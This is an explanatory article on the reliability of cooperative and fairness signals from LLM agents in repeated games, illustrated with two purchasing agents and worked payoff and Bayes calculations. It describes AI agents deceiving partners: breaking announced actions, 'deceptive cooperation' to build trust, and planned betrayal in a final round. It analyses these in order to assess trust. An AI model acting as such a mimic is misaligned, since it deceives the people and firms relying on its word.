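# How far cooperative and fairness signals from AI agents can be relied on in repeated interaction

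## Cooperative signals and what makes one reliable

A cooperative signal is a message or action that a partner can read as a sign that the sender will cooperate. Suppose two firms each leave their purchasing to an LLM agent, a large language model that chooses actions as well as writing text. The same two agents meet every month, when each firm runs short of a part that the other has in stock. Each agent decides whether to release the part at cost or hold it back. Releasing it costs the owner a little and saves the other firm much more. Before deciding, both agents announce that they will deal fairly.

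Anyone responsible for one of these agents has to judge how far to trust the other agent's announcement, because an agent that is about to hold back its stock can write the same sentence as one that is about to release it. Economists and biologists have studied this problem in people, firms and animals since the 1970s, and researchers who test AI agents have adopted many of their terms.

### Words and deeds

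Economists call announcements of this sort cheap talk, which Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, define as messages that are costless, nonbinding and nonverifiable. Sending the message does not change the sender's payoff, the sender can still act differently afterwards, and the receiver cannot check the message when it arrives. Researchers often design experiments on AI agents to have these properties. In Shi, Zhang and colleagues' *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), each model had a publicly announced action and then chose its real action in private, with no penalty for choosing differently.

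Actions can carry the same information. In *Words, Deeds, and Lies*, Duffy and Feltovich (2006) use "signal" for both messages and actions that a partner observes. They point out that an observed action is a signal for the present round, but was also a move in an earlier round that affected the payoff of the player who made it. If a purchasing agent released stock last month, its firm bore the expense whether or not anyone noticed.

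The distinction matters most for fairness signals, which are cooperative signals about how to divide something. An agent gives up nothing by saying "We will share the discount equally." If it actually offers half the discount, it gives up the extra amount it could have kept by making a smaller offer that its partner would still have accepted. An agent that refuses an unfair offer also gives up the small share it would have received.

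Past actions have a weakness as signals because they come from finished rounds, perhaps with a different partner, and the receiver has to guess whether the sender will act the same way again. A promise avoids this problem because it is about the sender's next move.

### The games

Most of the evidence on cooperative signals comes from a few simple games. In the donation game, which the purchasing agents play every month, each player can pay a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. Whatever the partner does, a player saves c by refusing. Refusing therefore earns more in a single round, even though both players would do better if both gave than if both refused.

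The donation game is a special case of the prisoner's dilemma. In both games, a player's payoff is R when both cooperate, S when the player alone cooperates, T when the player alone defects, and P when both defect. A game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. In the donation game, R + P also equals T + S. LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) note in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* that the players' total payoffs over many rounds therefore depend only on how often each player cooperated, not on when.

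In the stag hunt, by contrast, two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can catch rabbits alone. Hunting the stag is the best choice if the partner does too and the worst if the partner does not, so the problem is more the risk of miscoordination than the temptation to cheat.

In the public goods game, several players can put money or tokens into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all players, whether or not they contributed. Players get back less than one token for each token they contribute, so each earns more by keeping their tokens, but the group earns the most if everyone contributes. With two players, one token each and a multiplier m between 1 and 2, the game is again a prisoner's dilemma.

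The table gives the payoffs in each case. The payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma and one stag hunt are those Duffy and Feltovich used with students in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* (2000).

| Game | R | S | T | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game | b − c | −c | b | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma (Duffy and Feltovich) | 70 | 10 | 80 | 40 |
| Stag hunt (Duffy and Feltovich) | 70 | 10 | 55 | 55 |
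| Stag hunt (Farrell and Rabin) | 9 | 0 | 8 | 7 |
| Public goods game, two players | m − 1 | m/2 − 1 | m/2 | 0 |

The ultimatum game does not fit the table, because its players move in turn. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money. If the responder accepts, both receive their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, so refusals of low offers are evidence that the responder also cares about fairness or wants a reputation for it.

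### Equilibrium, stability and reciprocity

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is mutual defection. The stag hunt has one equilibrium in which both hunt stag and another in which both hunt rabbits (and a third in which both choose at random with fixed odds).

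Evolutionary stability applies to populations in which successful strategies spread, for instance because firms copy whichever purchasing agents earn most. John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the idea in 1973, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* gives their definition. An established strategy is stable if it does better against itself than any rare newcomer does against it. It is also stable if a newcomer does equally well against it, but the established strategy does better against the newcomer than the newcomer does against itself. In a one-round donation game, always giving is not stable because a newcomer that refuses earns b from the givers, who earn only b − c from each other. Always refusing is stable, since a lone giver among refusers earns −c while the refusers earn 0 from each other.

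Repetition can sustain cooperation through direct reciprocity, in which each player's behaviour depends on what the other did in earlier rounds. Tit for tat begins by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects once, then never cooperates again. LaPorte and colleagues observe that unconditional defection is no longer the best reply to tit for tat in a game of many rounds. The continuation probability, δ, is the chance that the same two agents meet for another round, and it has to be high enough for the threat of lost cooperation to deter defection. An agent that cooperates as long as its partner does and stops after a defection is a reciprocator. The purchasing agent's firm wants to know whether it is dealing with a reciprocator or a mimic, which sends the cooperative signal and then defects.

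### When a free message deserves belief

Cheap talk can be informative when the speaker has no incentive to lie. Farrell and Rabin give the example of a job applicant who knows her own ability and an employer who does not. If a less able applicant would be miserable in the demanding job, she has no reason to claim high ability, and the employer can safely believe whatever an applicant claims. But if the demanding job pays so well that everyone wants it, less able applicants have an incentive to lie. All applicants then claim high ability, and the employer learns nothing from the claim.

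They propose two tests for statements about intentions. A message is self-committing if a sender who is believed does best by acting on it. It is self-signalling if the sender wants the partner to believe it only when it is true. "I will cooperate" fails both tests in the prisoner's dilemma. It is not self-committing because, with the payoffs in the table, a sender whose partner cooperates earns 80 by breaking the promise and 70 by keeping it. It is not self-signalling because a sender who plans to defect also wants the partner to believe the promise and cooperate.

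In Duffy and Feltovich's stag hunt, the same message passes both tests because a rabbit hunter earns 55 whatever the partner does, and so gains nothing by lying. In Farrell and Rabin's version, a rabbit hunter earns 8 if the partner hunts stag and 7 if the partner also hunts rabbits, because a lone rabbit hunter has no competition. A rabbit hunter therefore gains slightly by falsely promising to hunt stag. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that this incentive to lie makes the promise worthless, but Farrell and Rabin suspected that it would still help a good deal.

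The repeated prisoner's dilemma is close to this last case. Farrell and Rabin describe two competing producers, one of which tells the other it will cut output if its rival does the same. If both would respond to cheating by returning to normal competition, and neither discounts the future too heavily, the proposal is self-committing, meaning that a producer who expects its rival to go along does best to go along too. But it is not self-signalling, because a producer that intends to cheat also profits from one period of the rival's restraint. The purchasing agents' announcements have the same defect. A reciprocator that expects reciprocity has good reason to do what it announced, but a mimic also has good reason to make that announcement. Farrell and Rabin add that the defect disappears if the punishment for cheating leaves the cheat sufficiently worse off than if cooperation had never begun.

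### Reliability as a change in belief

How reliable a signal is can be expressed as a number: how far it should move a partner's belief that the sender will cooperate. Bayes' rule gives the answer. Let p be the share of reciprocators among the agents one might meet, h the share of reciprocators that send the signal, and f the share of all other agents that send it. After receiving the signal, the partner should believe that it faces a reciprocator with probability

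p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f).

Suppose that 40% of agents are reciprocators and that 95% of reciprocators announce that they will deal fairly. Out of 1,000 agents, 400 are reciprocators and 380 of those make the announcement. If 90% of the other 600 also make it, that adds 540 announcements. A partner who hears one should then put the chance that the agent is a reciprocator at 380 in 920, or about 41%, which is only one percentage point higher than before. If only 20% of the others make it, they add 120 announcements, and the chance is 380 in 500, or 76%.

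The two cases differ only in how often the other agents announce fair dealing. When 90% of them do (f), raising the share of reciprocators that announce it (h) from 95% to 100% hardly helps, lifting the belief that a sender is a reciprocator only to about 43%. Silence is also more informative when fewer of the others send the signal. An agent that says nothing has a 25% probability of being a reciprocator if 90% of the others announce fair dealing, and a 4% probability if 20% do.

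Whether 41% or 76% is enough to act on depends on the payoffs and how long the relationship is likely to last. One way to lower f is to make sending the signal reduce the sender's payoff.

Duffy and Feltovich compared how well messages and past actions predicted cooperation. Their players, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, met a new partner in each of ten rounds. In one version, a randomly chosen member of each pair sent a costless message about the move they intended to make. In another, the partner instead saw what that member had done in the previous round against someone else. In the prisoner's dilemma, these chosen players cooperated in about 39% of rounds in both versions. They cooperated 51% of the time after sending a cooperative message and 63% of the time after being seen to have cooperated. Past cooperation was the better predictor because players who defected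 were less likely to have cooperated in the previous round than to send a cooperative message. About 52% of decisions to defect followed a cooperative message, while 25% followed observed cooperation. For decisions to cooperate, the shares were about 86% and 67%.

Whether messages or past actions better predict a sender's next move depends on the game. In the stag hunt, where senders had no reason to lie, messages matched the next move 88.9% of the time and past actions 80.0%. In the prisoner's dilemma, messages matched it 62.8% of the time and past actions 71.7%. Receivers who get both signals can also do worse than those who get only one. In their later experiment, Duffy and Feltovich found that results were generally at least as good as with a single signal when the message and the past action agreed, but comparable to having no signal when they conflicted.

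These figures may not fully apply to AI agents. Past actions predicted later ones partly because people tend to repeat what they did before. Even in the control version of the prisoner's dilemma, where nobody was watching, players who had cooperated in one round were more than twice as likely to cooperate in the next. An LLM agent may lack this consistency, because its operator can replace its instructions or the model itself from one month to the next. An agent may also cooperate for a while just to gain trust, which is called deceptive cooperation, and its record is then a poor guide to its later behavior.

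### Truth, influence and duration

People who call a signal reliable may mean that it is true, that it changes what the partner does, or that the cooperation it produces lasts. These are separate claims, but people often present evidence for one as evidence for another.

A signal about intentions is true if the sender then does what it announced. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi and colleagues found that the models departed from their announced action in about 56.6% of scenarios, although the experimenters had assigned the announcements. A signal can also be untrue without being a lie. *Empty Commitments* (2026) takes an older idea from the philosophy of language, that a promise is defective when the speaker cannot perform it, and applies it to LLM agents. A purchasing agent that promises to return a favour next month, but keeps no memory between sessions, makes such a promise without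 planning to cheat.

A signal has influence if it changes what the receiver does. In Duffy and Feltovich's prisoner's dilemma, students cooperated 50% of the time after receiving a cooperative message and 16% after a message announcing defection, even though defecting paid more in either case. In a trust game, where an investor hands over money and hopes for a return, Bracht and Feltovich found that seeing the other player's previous decision raised cooperation substantially, while cheap talk had little effect.

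To influence the receiver, a signal must also have a meaning both sides share. Farrell and Rabin note that there is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores all messages and the sender therefore has no reason to make them informative. They thought this absurd for people who share a language, but it is less absurd for AI agents. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), LLM agents played a repeated donation game in which recipients could pass on a two-valued signal about donors. Cooperation dropped sharply in most models when the agents had no shared interpretation of the two values. Models can also interpret ordinary language differently. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues studied repeated games among three frontier models and found that some treated announcements as binding and others as cheap talk. The resulting gap in payoffs lasted through all ten rounds.

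Duration is the hardest of the three to establish because it takes many rounds to observe. In Duffy and Feltovich's prisoner's dilemma, free messages raised overall cooperation from 22% to 40%, but cooperation still declined from the early rounds to the late ones. Song, Shen and Han (2025), in *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation*, report the same pattern in the wider experimental literature, where the benefit of talk often fades when anonymous players meet only once and tends to persist when the same individuals play repeatedly. The purchasing agents have that advantage only as long as each can tell that its partner is the same as last month's.

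## Working out whether a false signal pays

A false cooperative signal benefits the sender if it gains more by announcing cooperation and then defecting than by keeping its word. An analyst can check this by listing both sides' payoffs for every combination of moves and seeing whether an agent that plans to defect does better when its partner expects cooperation. If it does no better, it has no reason to lie. Otherwise, whether lying is worthwhile depends on how much the agent would lose in later rounds after its partner found out.

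### Claims about facts

One purchasing agent might begin by telling the other something only it knows, such as how much of a part its firm needs. Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled this situation in *Strategic Information Transmission*. An informed sender sends a message that has no direct effect on either party, and an uninformed receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The two want somewhat different actions.

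In a standard version of the model, the sender's need is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The receiver wants to release exactly that amount, while the sender wants that amount plus a fixed extra, k. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the amount released and the amount it wants.

Exact figures cannot be credible here. If the receiver believed them, the sender would add k to its true need, and if the receiver subtracted k to correct for this, the sender would add 2k. Farrell and Rabin explain that rough claims can still be credible, because the only available lie may be too large to benefit the sender.

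Suppose that k is 0.1 and that the sender says only whether its need is below or above 0.3. The receiver releases the average need in the reported range, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". A sender that needs 0.2 would like to get 0.3, so it tells the truth, because 0.15 is closer to 0.3 than 0.65 is. The dividing line has to fall at 0.3 because a sender that needs exactly that amount would like 0.4, which is halfway between the two releases, and so has no preference between the messages.

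In general, the line falls at 1/2 − 2k, so it reaches zero when k is 1/4. When k is 1/4 or more, the only equilibrium is babbling. With a smaller k, the sender can sometimes divide the scale into more than two ranges. Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium the sender in effect reports only which range the truth lies in, and that the best equilibrium is more informative when the two sides' preferences are more alike. Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum* to the paper, corrected mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem stands.

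Simple learning programs come close to these predictions. *Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2024) tested two reinforcement learning algorithms on a version of the game with six possible facts and six messages that had no meaning at the start. The algorithms came to favour whatever had earned them the most and experimented less over time. They met up to ten million times but kept no memory of past rounds, so each meeting was in effect a single encounter. In 1,000 simulations at each level of conflict, they nearly always settled into an equilibrium, and the messages carried less information as k grew. When k was between about 0.1 and 0.3, where some communication is possible but perfect communication is not, they reached the most or second most informative equilibrium.

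Some information therefore passes between self-interested programs even when their interests conflict, although the receiver does not always benefit. In a variant where low values were more likely than high ones, the receiver did worse than if it had ignored the messages, and Condorelli and Furlan had no convincing explanation for this. They also note that people in laboratory versions of the game reveal more than even the most informative equilibrium predicts. They leave open how algorithms that can use ordinary language would behave.

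"I am a reciprocator" is also a claim about a fact, but mimics and reciprocators both want their partner to believe it, and neither gives up anything by saying it. In equilibrium, the partner therefore learns nothing from the statement.

### Promises in a single meeting

Unlike a claim about a fact, a promise that the partner believes can change what the sender wants to do. Farrell and Rabin's two tests each depend on whether a difference between two payoffs is positive. A promise is self-committing only if R − T, the sender's gain from keeping a promise its partner believes, is positive. It is not self-signalling if T − P, a defector's gain when its partner cooperates, is positive.

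In a stag hunt with R = 5, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1, a hunter whose partner believes its promise to hunt stag earns 5 by keeping the promise and 3 by breaking it, so the promise is worth keeping. But a hunter that is going after rabbits anyway earns 3 if its partner hunts stag and 1 if its partner also hunts rabbits. A false promise that gets the partner to switch from rabbits to stag therefore gains the hunter 2 and leaves the partner with 0.

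Aumann's objection in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990) rests on this incentive to lie. He concluded that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do" (quoted in Charness, *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, 2000).

It may seem odd that a hunter would plan to catch rabbits and miss out on 5. A cautious one might do so if it doubts that its partner will trust it. Let q be the probability that the partner hunts stag. Hunting stag then earns 5q on average, while hunting rabbits earns 3q + (1 − q), so stag is the better choice only if q is at least 1/3. For any stag hunt, the threshold is

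(P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

The table compares this game with the two stag hunts described earlier and with a donation game in which b = 3 and c = 1.

| Game | Gain from keeping a believed promise (R − T) | Defector's gain if its partner cooperates (T − P) | Confidence needed to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt (5, 0, 3, 1) | 2 | 2 | 33% |
| Stag hunt (Farrell and Rabin) | 1 | 1 | 87.5% |
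| Stag hunt (Duffy and Feltovich) | 15 | 0 | 75% |
| Donation game (b = 3, c = 1) | −1 | 3 | No level is enough |

In Farrell and Rabin's stag hunt, which they took from Aumann, a defector gains less from a false promise than in the game with R = 5. But hunting stag is so risky that a hunter has to be 87.5% sure its partner will do the same. Many more hunters would therefore promise to hunt stag and then play safe.

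Experiments support Aumann's view of which promises are weak. Messages were mostly true in Duffy and Feltovich's stag hunt, where players gained nothing from a false promise. *When are Nash equilibria self-enforcing?* reports tests of free messages in several two-player coordination games. Messages could move players towards the better equilibrium, but their effect depended on the payoffs. Agreements were fragile when each player strictly preferred the other to make a particular choice, as happens whenever T is greater than P.

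In the donation game, the promise fails both tests, and a receiver that cares only about its own payoff should refuse to donate in a single meeting, however convincing the promise is.

### Adding future rounds

Repetition changes this because cheating can cost the sender its partner's future cooperation. Suppose the partner plays grim trigger. An agent that always cooperates earns R now, R again with probability δ, R a third time with probability δ², and so on, which adds up to R / (1 − δ). An agent that defects now earns T once. After that both sides defect, which is worth δP / (1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

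R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

In the donation game, T − R equals c and T − P equals b, so the condition is δ ≥ c/b. With b = 3 and c = 1, the chance of another meeting must be at least 1/3. Waiting to defect later does not help the agent, because it faces the same comparison in every round.

The condition concerns the sender's incentives, so δ should be the sender's own estimate of the chance of another meeting. Suppose a purchasing agent puts that chance at 25% because its firm is about to switch suppliers, while its partner puts it at 80%. For the purchasing agent, cooperating with a reciprocator is worth 2 / 0.75, or about 2.67, and cheating is worth 3, so it does better by breaking its promise to cooperate, even though the promise looks sound to the partner.

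Even when δ is high enough, cooperation is only one of the possible equilibria. If both agents always defect, neither can gain by changing its own behaviour, however long the relationship lasts. The receiver still has to estimate how likely this partner is to be a reciprocator.

### How confident the receiver has to be

Let p be the probability that the partner is a reciprocator playing grim trigger, and suppose that all other partners always defect. The receiver can open with cooperation and continue only if its partner does the same. This earns (b − c) / (1 − δ) from a reciprocator and loses c to a defector. Alternatively, it can always defect, which earns b once from a reciprocator and nothing from a defector. Opening with cooperation is at least as good if

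p(b − c) / (1 − δ) − (1 − p)c ≥ pb,

which simplifies to

p ≥ c(1 − δ) / (δ(b − c)).

With b = 3 and c = 1, the receiver must believe there is at least a 0.125 probability that the sender is a reciprocator for cooperation to be worth trying if δ is 0.8, and at least 0.5 if δ is 0.5. When δ equals c/b, the threshold is 1, so cooperation is worth trying only if the receiver is certain that the sender is a reciprocator.

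In the earlier example with 1,000 agents, a receiver that heard an announcement of fair dealing was 41% sure that it faced a reciprocator if most other agents also made the announcement, and 76% sure if few of them did. When δ is 0.5, the receiver does better by always defecting in the first case and by opening with cooperation in the second. At 41%, opening with cooperation earns 0.41 × 4 − 0.59 × 1 = 1.05 on average, and always defecting earns 0.41 × 3 = 1.23. At 76%, the averages are 2.80 for opening with cooperation and 2.28 for always defecting.

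When δ is 0.8, the receiver's 40% belief before the announcement and both beliefs after it are far above the 12.5% threshold. The announcement therefore makes no difference, and the receiver should cooperate because the relationship is likely to last. Silence can still matter if few of the other agents announce fair dealing, because an agent that says nothing then has only a 4% chance of being a reciprocator, and the receiver should hold back its stock. If most of them announce it, the chance after silence is 25%, and the receiver should still cooperate.

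The same threshold determines whether a sender gains by lying. Suppose its announcement persuades every reciprocator to open with cooperation. If the sender then defects, it earns b from each reciprocator and nothing from the rest. If it keeps its word, it earns (b − c) / (1 − δ) from each reciprocator and loses c to each of the rest. The receiver had to compare the same payoffs, so lying earns more when reciprocators make up less than the threshold share of the sender's partners. With δ at 0.8, a sender certain that its partner is a reciprocator gets 3 by cheating and 10 by cooperating.

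All this assumes that a cheat must keep dealing with the partner it cheated. An agent that can switch every month to a new partner with no knowledge of its past earns 3 a month by cheating and 2 a month by cooperating. That agent does better by cheating at every value of δ, because the only partner that would punish it is the one it has left.

### Choosing between equilibria

If mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, two agents who are willing to reciprocate may still defect because neither is confident enough that the other will cooperate. A cooperative message does not change the payoffs, but it can make both agents confident enough to choose cooperation, which is the better equilibrium.

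Talk is less effective when the agents disagree about how to cooperate. For example, the two firms might agree to pool their stock, but each might want it in its own warehouse. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, studied a game with payoffs of this kind and found that free talk can achieve partial coordination, but never complete coordination if there is even a small conflict. Both agents may keep announcing their own favourite plan, which settles nothing. But Farrell and Rabin cite a later result of Rabin's showing that, with enough rounds of talk, each player can expect at least what it would get from the other's favourite equilibrium, since it can always give way.

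### When actions go wrong by accident

Agents can also use messages to explain mistakes. A purchasing agent may release a part that the carrier then loses, and the agent's partner sees only that nothing arrived. If the partner were playing grim trigger, it would end cooperation for good.

Accidents like this make both thresholds too optimistic. Suppose that each intended action has a 1/8 chance of turning into its opposite, and that two agents playing grim trigger both intend to cooperate. The chance that both actions come out as cooperation is 49/64, so an accident ends cooperation in almost a quarter of rounds. If one of the agents intends to defect, the chance that both actions still look cooperative is 7/64. The difference, 42/64, is how much an agent lowers the chance of continued cooperation by cheating. Cooperating is then worthwhile if

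δ × (42/64) × (b − c) / (1 − δ × 49/64) ≥ c.

With δ at 7/8, b has to be at least about 1.57 times c. Without accidents, 1.14 times would be enough.

*I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2017) used these values of δ and the error rate to test whether stated intentions help. The 312 participants at the University of Nottingham played repeated donation games that lasted eight rounds on average, and changed partners after each game. About half of them had to send one of two messages with every move, "I chose A" or "I chose B", where A was cooperation. The messages worked more like excuses and confessions than promises, because the partner saw the message and the actual outcome together, after making their own choice for that round.

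An earlier draft, *Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games* (2016), gives the payoffs for the experiment's two versions. Cooperating cost a player 2 points in both, but it gave the partner 3 points in one and 4 in the other. With a benefit of 3, b is only 1.5 times c, which is too low for grim trigger to sustain cooperation. With a benefit of 4, grim trigger can sustain it, but a player has to be about 57% sure that its partner is a reciprocator, compared with 14% if there were no accidents.

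| Share of moves intended as cooperation | Benefit 3, no messages | Benefit 3, messages | Benefit 4, no messages | Benefit 4, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round of each game | 39% | 28% | 47% | 60% |
| All rounds | 25% | 21% | 33% | 44% |

Messages raised cooperation only where grim trigger could already sustain it. With the lower benefit, first-round cooperation fell when players could send messages, but the drop was only marginally significant, and the change over all rounds was not significant. Arechar and colleagues tentatively suggest that players became more suspicious because they had no reason to believe the messages. In theory, completely honest messages would have made cooperation possible even with the lower benefit, because players could have ignored accidents and punished only intended defections, but the payoffs gave them no reason to be honest.

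Most messages matched the move the player intended, 68% in the version with the lower benefit and 78% in the version with the higher one, though nearly every player lied at least once. Many of the true messages came from players who intended to cooperate and so had no reason to lie. Players who intended to defect said so only about 60% of the time in both versions, and less than half the time when it was their first defection in a game.

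The excuse "I meant to cooperate" was therefore weak evidence that a defection was accidental. When an apparent defection came with a cooperative message, it really was an accident in 24% of cases with the higher benefit and 8% with the lower one. Players seem to have taken account of this, responding to such a defection with honest cooperation 33% of the time with the higher benefit and 14% with the lower. Their response also depended on the partner's record. With the higher benefit, they forgave the defection 52% of the time if the partner had cooperated and said so in the previous round, but only 16% if the partner had made the same excuse in that round.

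Lying was profitable when the benefit was lower. One in five participants in that condition opened at least three-quarters of their games by defecting while claiming to cooperate. They earned 0.43 points a round, compared with 0.24 for everyone else. When the benefit was higher, participants who usually opened with honest cooperation earned 0.95 points a round, compared with 0.85 for the others.

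Persistent liars did well even with the higher benefit, which that comparison does not show. Arechar and colleagues estimated each participant's strategy. Players who always defected while claiming to cooperate earned 0.99 a round, slightly more than the average of 0.91 for cooperative strategies. They made up only about 6% of participants, so the 0.99 figure comes from only a few people. Another 22% always defected and admitted it, earning 0.80. Most constant defectors were therefore giving up money by being honest. Arechar and colleagues suggest that players may have felt uncomfortable lying, or had not learned that it paid. Neither explanation is a safe reason to trust an AI agent, which may feel no such discomfort and may have much more practice.

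The experiment allowed only two messages, and free-form messages often have larger effects in other games. Arechar and colleagues also cite a repeated pricing game with fully visible actions, where messages that were free to send could still harm cooperation, while messages that cost something to send increased it.

### Unknown payoffs and last rounds

An agent deciding whether to rely on a signal seldom knows its partner's payoffs, and these can change from month to month. Suppose that releasing a part usually costs 1 but that a shortage raises the cost to 4 this month. If the partner plays grim trigger, cheating now costs the sender its future gains from cooperation, which are worth

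δ(b − c) / (1 − δ).

With b = 3 and c = 1 in normal months, future cooperation is worth 8 to the sender if δ is 0.8 and 2 if δ is 0.5. The sender should keep its promise in the first case and break it in the second. Its partner may not know that this month is different, and if the partner relies on average costs, its predictions will be least accurate when the sender is most tempted to cheat.

Payoffs can also differ from the money at stake. Farrell and Rabin point out that people playing a prisoner's dilemma for moderate sums often behave as if it were a coordination game, in which each wants to cooperate as long as the other does. They have reason to keep a promise to cooperate even in a single round. An AI agent's goals depend on its training and instructions, and its partner cannot work them out from the price of the parts. The calculation therefore overstates the risk from an agent that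 wants to cooperate for its own sake and understates the risk from one whose operator rewards it only for this month's savings.

The calculation also assumes there is always a chance of another round. If both purchasing agents know that their contract ends in December, neither has anything to lose by defecting that month. Since both will defect in December whatever happens in November, cooperating in November earns no reward, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. In theory, then, cooperation never starts, though in practice it often does. Arechar and colleagues note that in experiments with a fixed number of rounds and no communication, cooperation eventually breaks down.

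The receiver is in more danger when only the sender knows the end date. If a firm plans to replace its purchasing agent after November, that agent's δ in November is zero, but its partner may still be counting on an 80% chance of another meeting. The agent can cooperate and keep its promises until November to build trust, intending to betray that trust in its last month.

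## Testing whether cooperation survives agents that fake the signal

Whether a false signal is profitable depends partly on how many cooperative agents there are to exploit, and that number can change. If firms replace their purchasing agents with whichever kind has been earning the most, agents that profit from false signals will become more common. Announcements of fair dealing will then be a weaker guide to how the sender will behave, so a signal that was reliable last year may no longer be.

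### The invasion test

Evolutionary game theorists use an invasion test to check whether a strategy is evolutionarily stable. They take a population in which every agent uses one strategy, add a few agents that use another, and compare what the two kinds earn. Because the newcomers are rare, they almost always meet established agents. If they earn more in those meetings than established agents earn from each other, their strategy spreads.

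If the two payoffs are equal, the rare meetings with newcomers determine the outcome. Some models let newcomers in more easily. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Pre-Play Communication*, Sobel and Kim (1995) gave a chance of entry to any strategy that does at least as well as the worst-performing strategy in the current population.

### The secret handshake

Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, used this kind of test to ask how a population stuck in a poor equilibrium could escape. He imagined a mutant that sends a signal without reducing its own fitness, and changes its behaviour when its partner sends the same signal. He called this the secret handshake.

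Suppose the purchasing agents play the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, each pair meets only once, and every agent says nothing and refuses to release its stock. They all earn 0. A few newcomers then begin using a particular phrase and release stock only to agents that use it too. The newcomers earn 0 from the established agents, just as the established agents do from each other, but they earn 2 from other newcomers, so they invade.

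A mimic that uses the phrase but refuses to release its stock earns 3 from each handshaker, while handshakers earn only 2 from each other. Mimics therefore invade, and the population goes back to earning 0, though everyone now uses the phrase. Robson concluded that a population in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma can reach the better outcome only temporarily.

In the stag hunt, the handshake lasts because mimics cannot invade. With the payoffs R = 5, S = 0, T = 3 and P = 1, handshakers who hunt stag together earn 5 each, while a mimic who gives the signal and then hunts rabbits earns 3 from them.

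Robson also thought his argument seemed to make the evolution of cooperation "ultimately inevitable" in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. With the purchasing agents' payoffs and δ at 0.8, a reciprocator earns 10 from another reciprocator, while a mimic earns only 3.

The handshake also helps reciprocators spread when they are rare. Without it, reciprocators earn more than defectors only if they make up more than 12.5% of the population, the same threshold that determined whether cooperation was worth trying for a receiver. With the handshake, reciprocators can refuse silent agents from the first month, and even a few of them can invade.

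"Inevitable" still looks too strong. Once defectors have learned the phrase, it no longer protects reciprocators, and the 12.5% threshold returns. An established population of reciprocators can also become vulnerable to mimics, the defectors that give the signal. Agents that give the signal and then cooperate unconditionally earn the same 10 from reciprocators as reciprocators earn from each other, so they can multiply by chance. These agents keep cooperating with a mimic, which earns 15 from each of them. When unconditional cooperators make up more than 7/12 of the population, or about 58%, mimics earn more than reciprocators do.

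### Green beards and new handshakes

Biologists know a version of this problem as the green-beard effect. William Hamilton proposed in 1964 that a gene could spread by producing a visible trait, the ability to recognise that trait in others, and a tendency to help those that have it. Richard Dawkins later used a green beard as his example of the trait. Such a gene is vulnerable to a mutation that preserves the beard but removes the tendency to help.

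Biologists have found several green-beard genes, though many had doubted that any existed. In the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum*, one such gene makes a protein that helps cells stick together and form the body that produces spores. When researchers mixed cells with and without a working copy of the gene, 82% of the spores came from cells that had one. This signal is hard to fake because the stickiness that identifies a cell as a partner is also how it contributes to the group. Words are much easier to fake, since an agent can promise to deal fairly and then not do so.

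When mimics have made one handshake useless, cooperators can start again with another. Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999) studied this cycle in *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, using a handshake that lowered the sender's payoff. Their working paper reports that as new strategies become extremely rare, the population cooperates half the time on average. The published version (2001) claims only that it cooperates for some positive fraction of the time. In simulations where new strategies appeared more often, cooperation could last for long periods. It generally did better when the payoff from mutual cooperation was much higher than from mutual defection and cheating added little, although in some cases a higher reward for cheating led to more cooperation.

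In *Co-evolution of pre-play signaling and cooperation*, Santos, Pacheco and Skyrms (2011) modelled a finite population whose signals had no meaning at the start. Agents came to respond differently to different signals, and cooperative strategies did better when more signals were available.

A simple calculation suggests one reason why cooperation should last longer and recover faster when there are more possible phrases. Suppose that newcomers pick one of n phrases at random and that the established cooperators all use the same one. A new defector can exploit them only if it picks their phrase, which has probability 1/n. After mimics have taken over that phrase, new handshakers pick a different one with probability (n − 1)/n. With two phrases, both probabilities are 50%. With ten, the defector's chance falls to 10% and the new handshakers' chance rises to 90%.

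This protection depends on mimics finding the phrase by luck. An LLM agent can copy a phrase as soon as it reads it, so a larger choice of phrases gives much less protection once outsiders can see the messages. *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour, 2026) covers a different case, in which signals that take resources to produce can evolve alongside cooperation.

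### Four strategies and a reasoning cost

In *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation*, Song and colleagues let four strategies compete. Before every donation game, each player decides whether to signal that it intends to cooperate, and it sees the other's signal before choosing its action.

- Unconditional cooperators (UC in the paper) signal and cooperate with everyone.
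- Conditional cooperators (CC) signal, but cooperate only with partners that signal too.
- Silent defectors (UD) never signal and always defect.
- Mimics (CD, for "strategic defection") signal and always defect.

A conditional cooperator differs from a reciprocator because it responds to its partner's signal and remembers nothing about what that partner did before.

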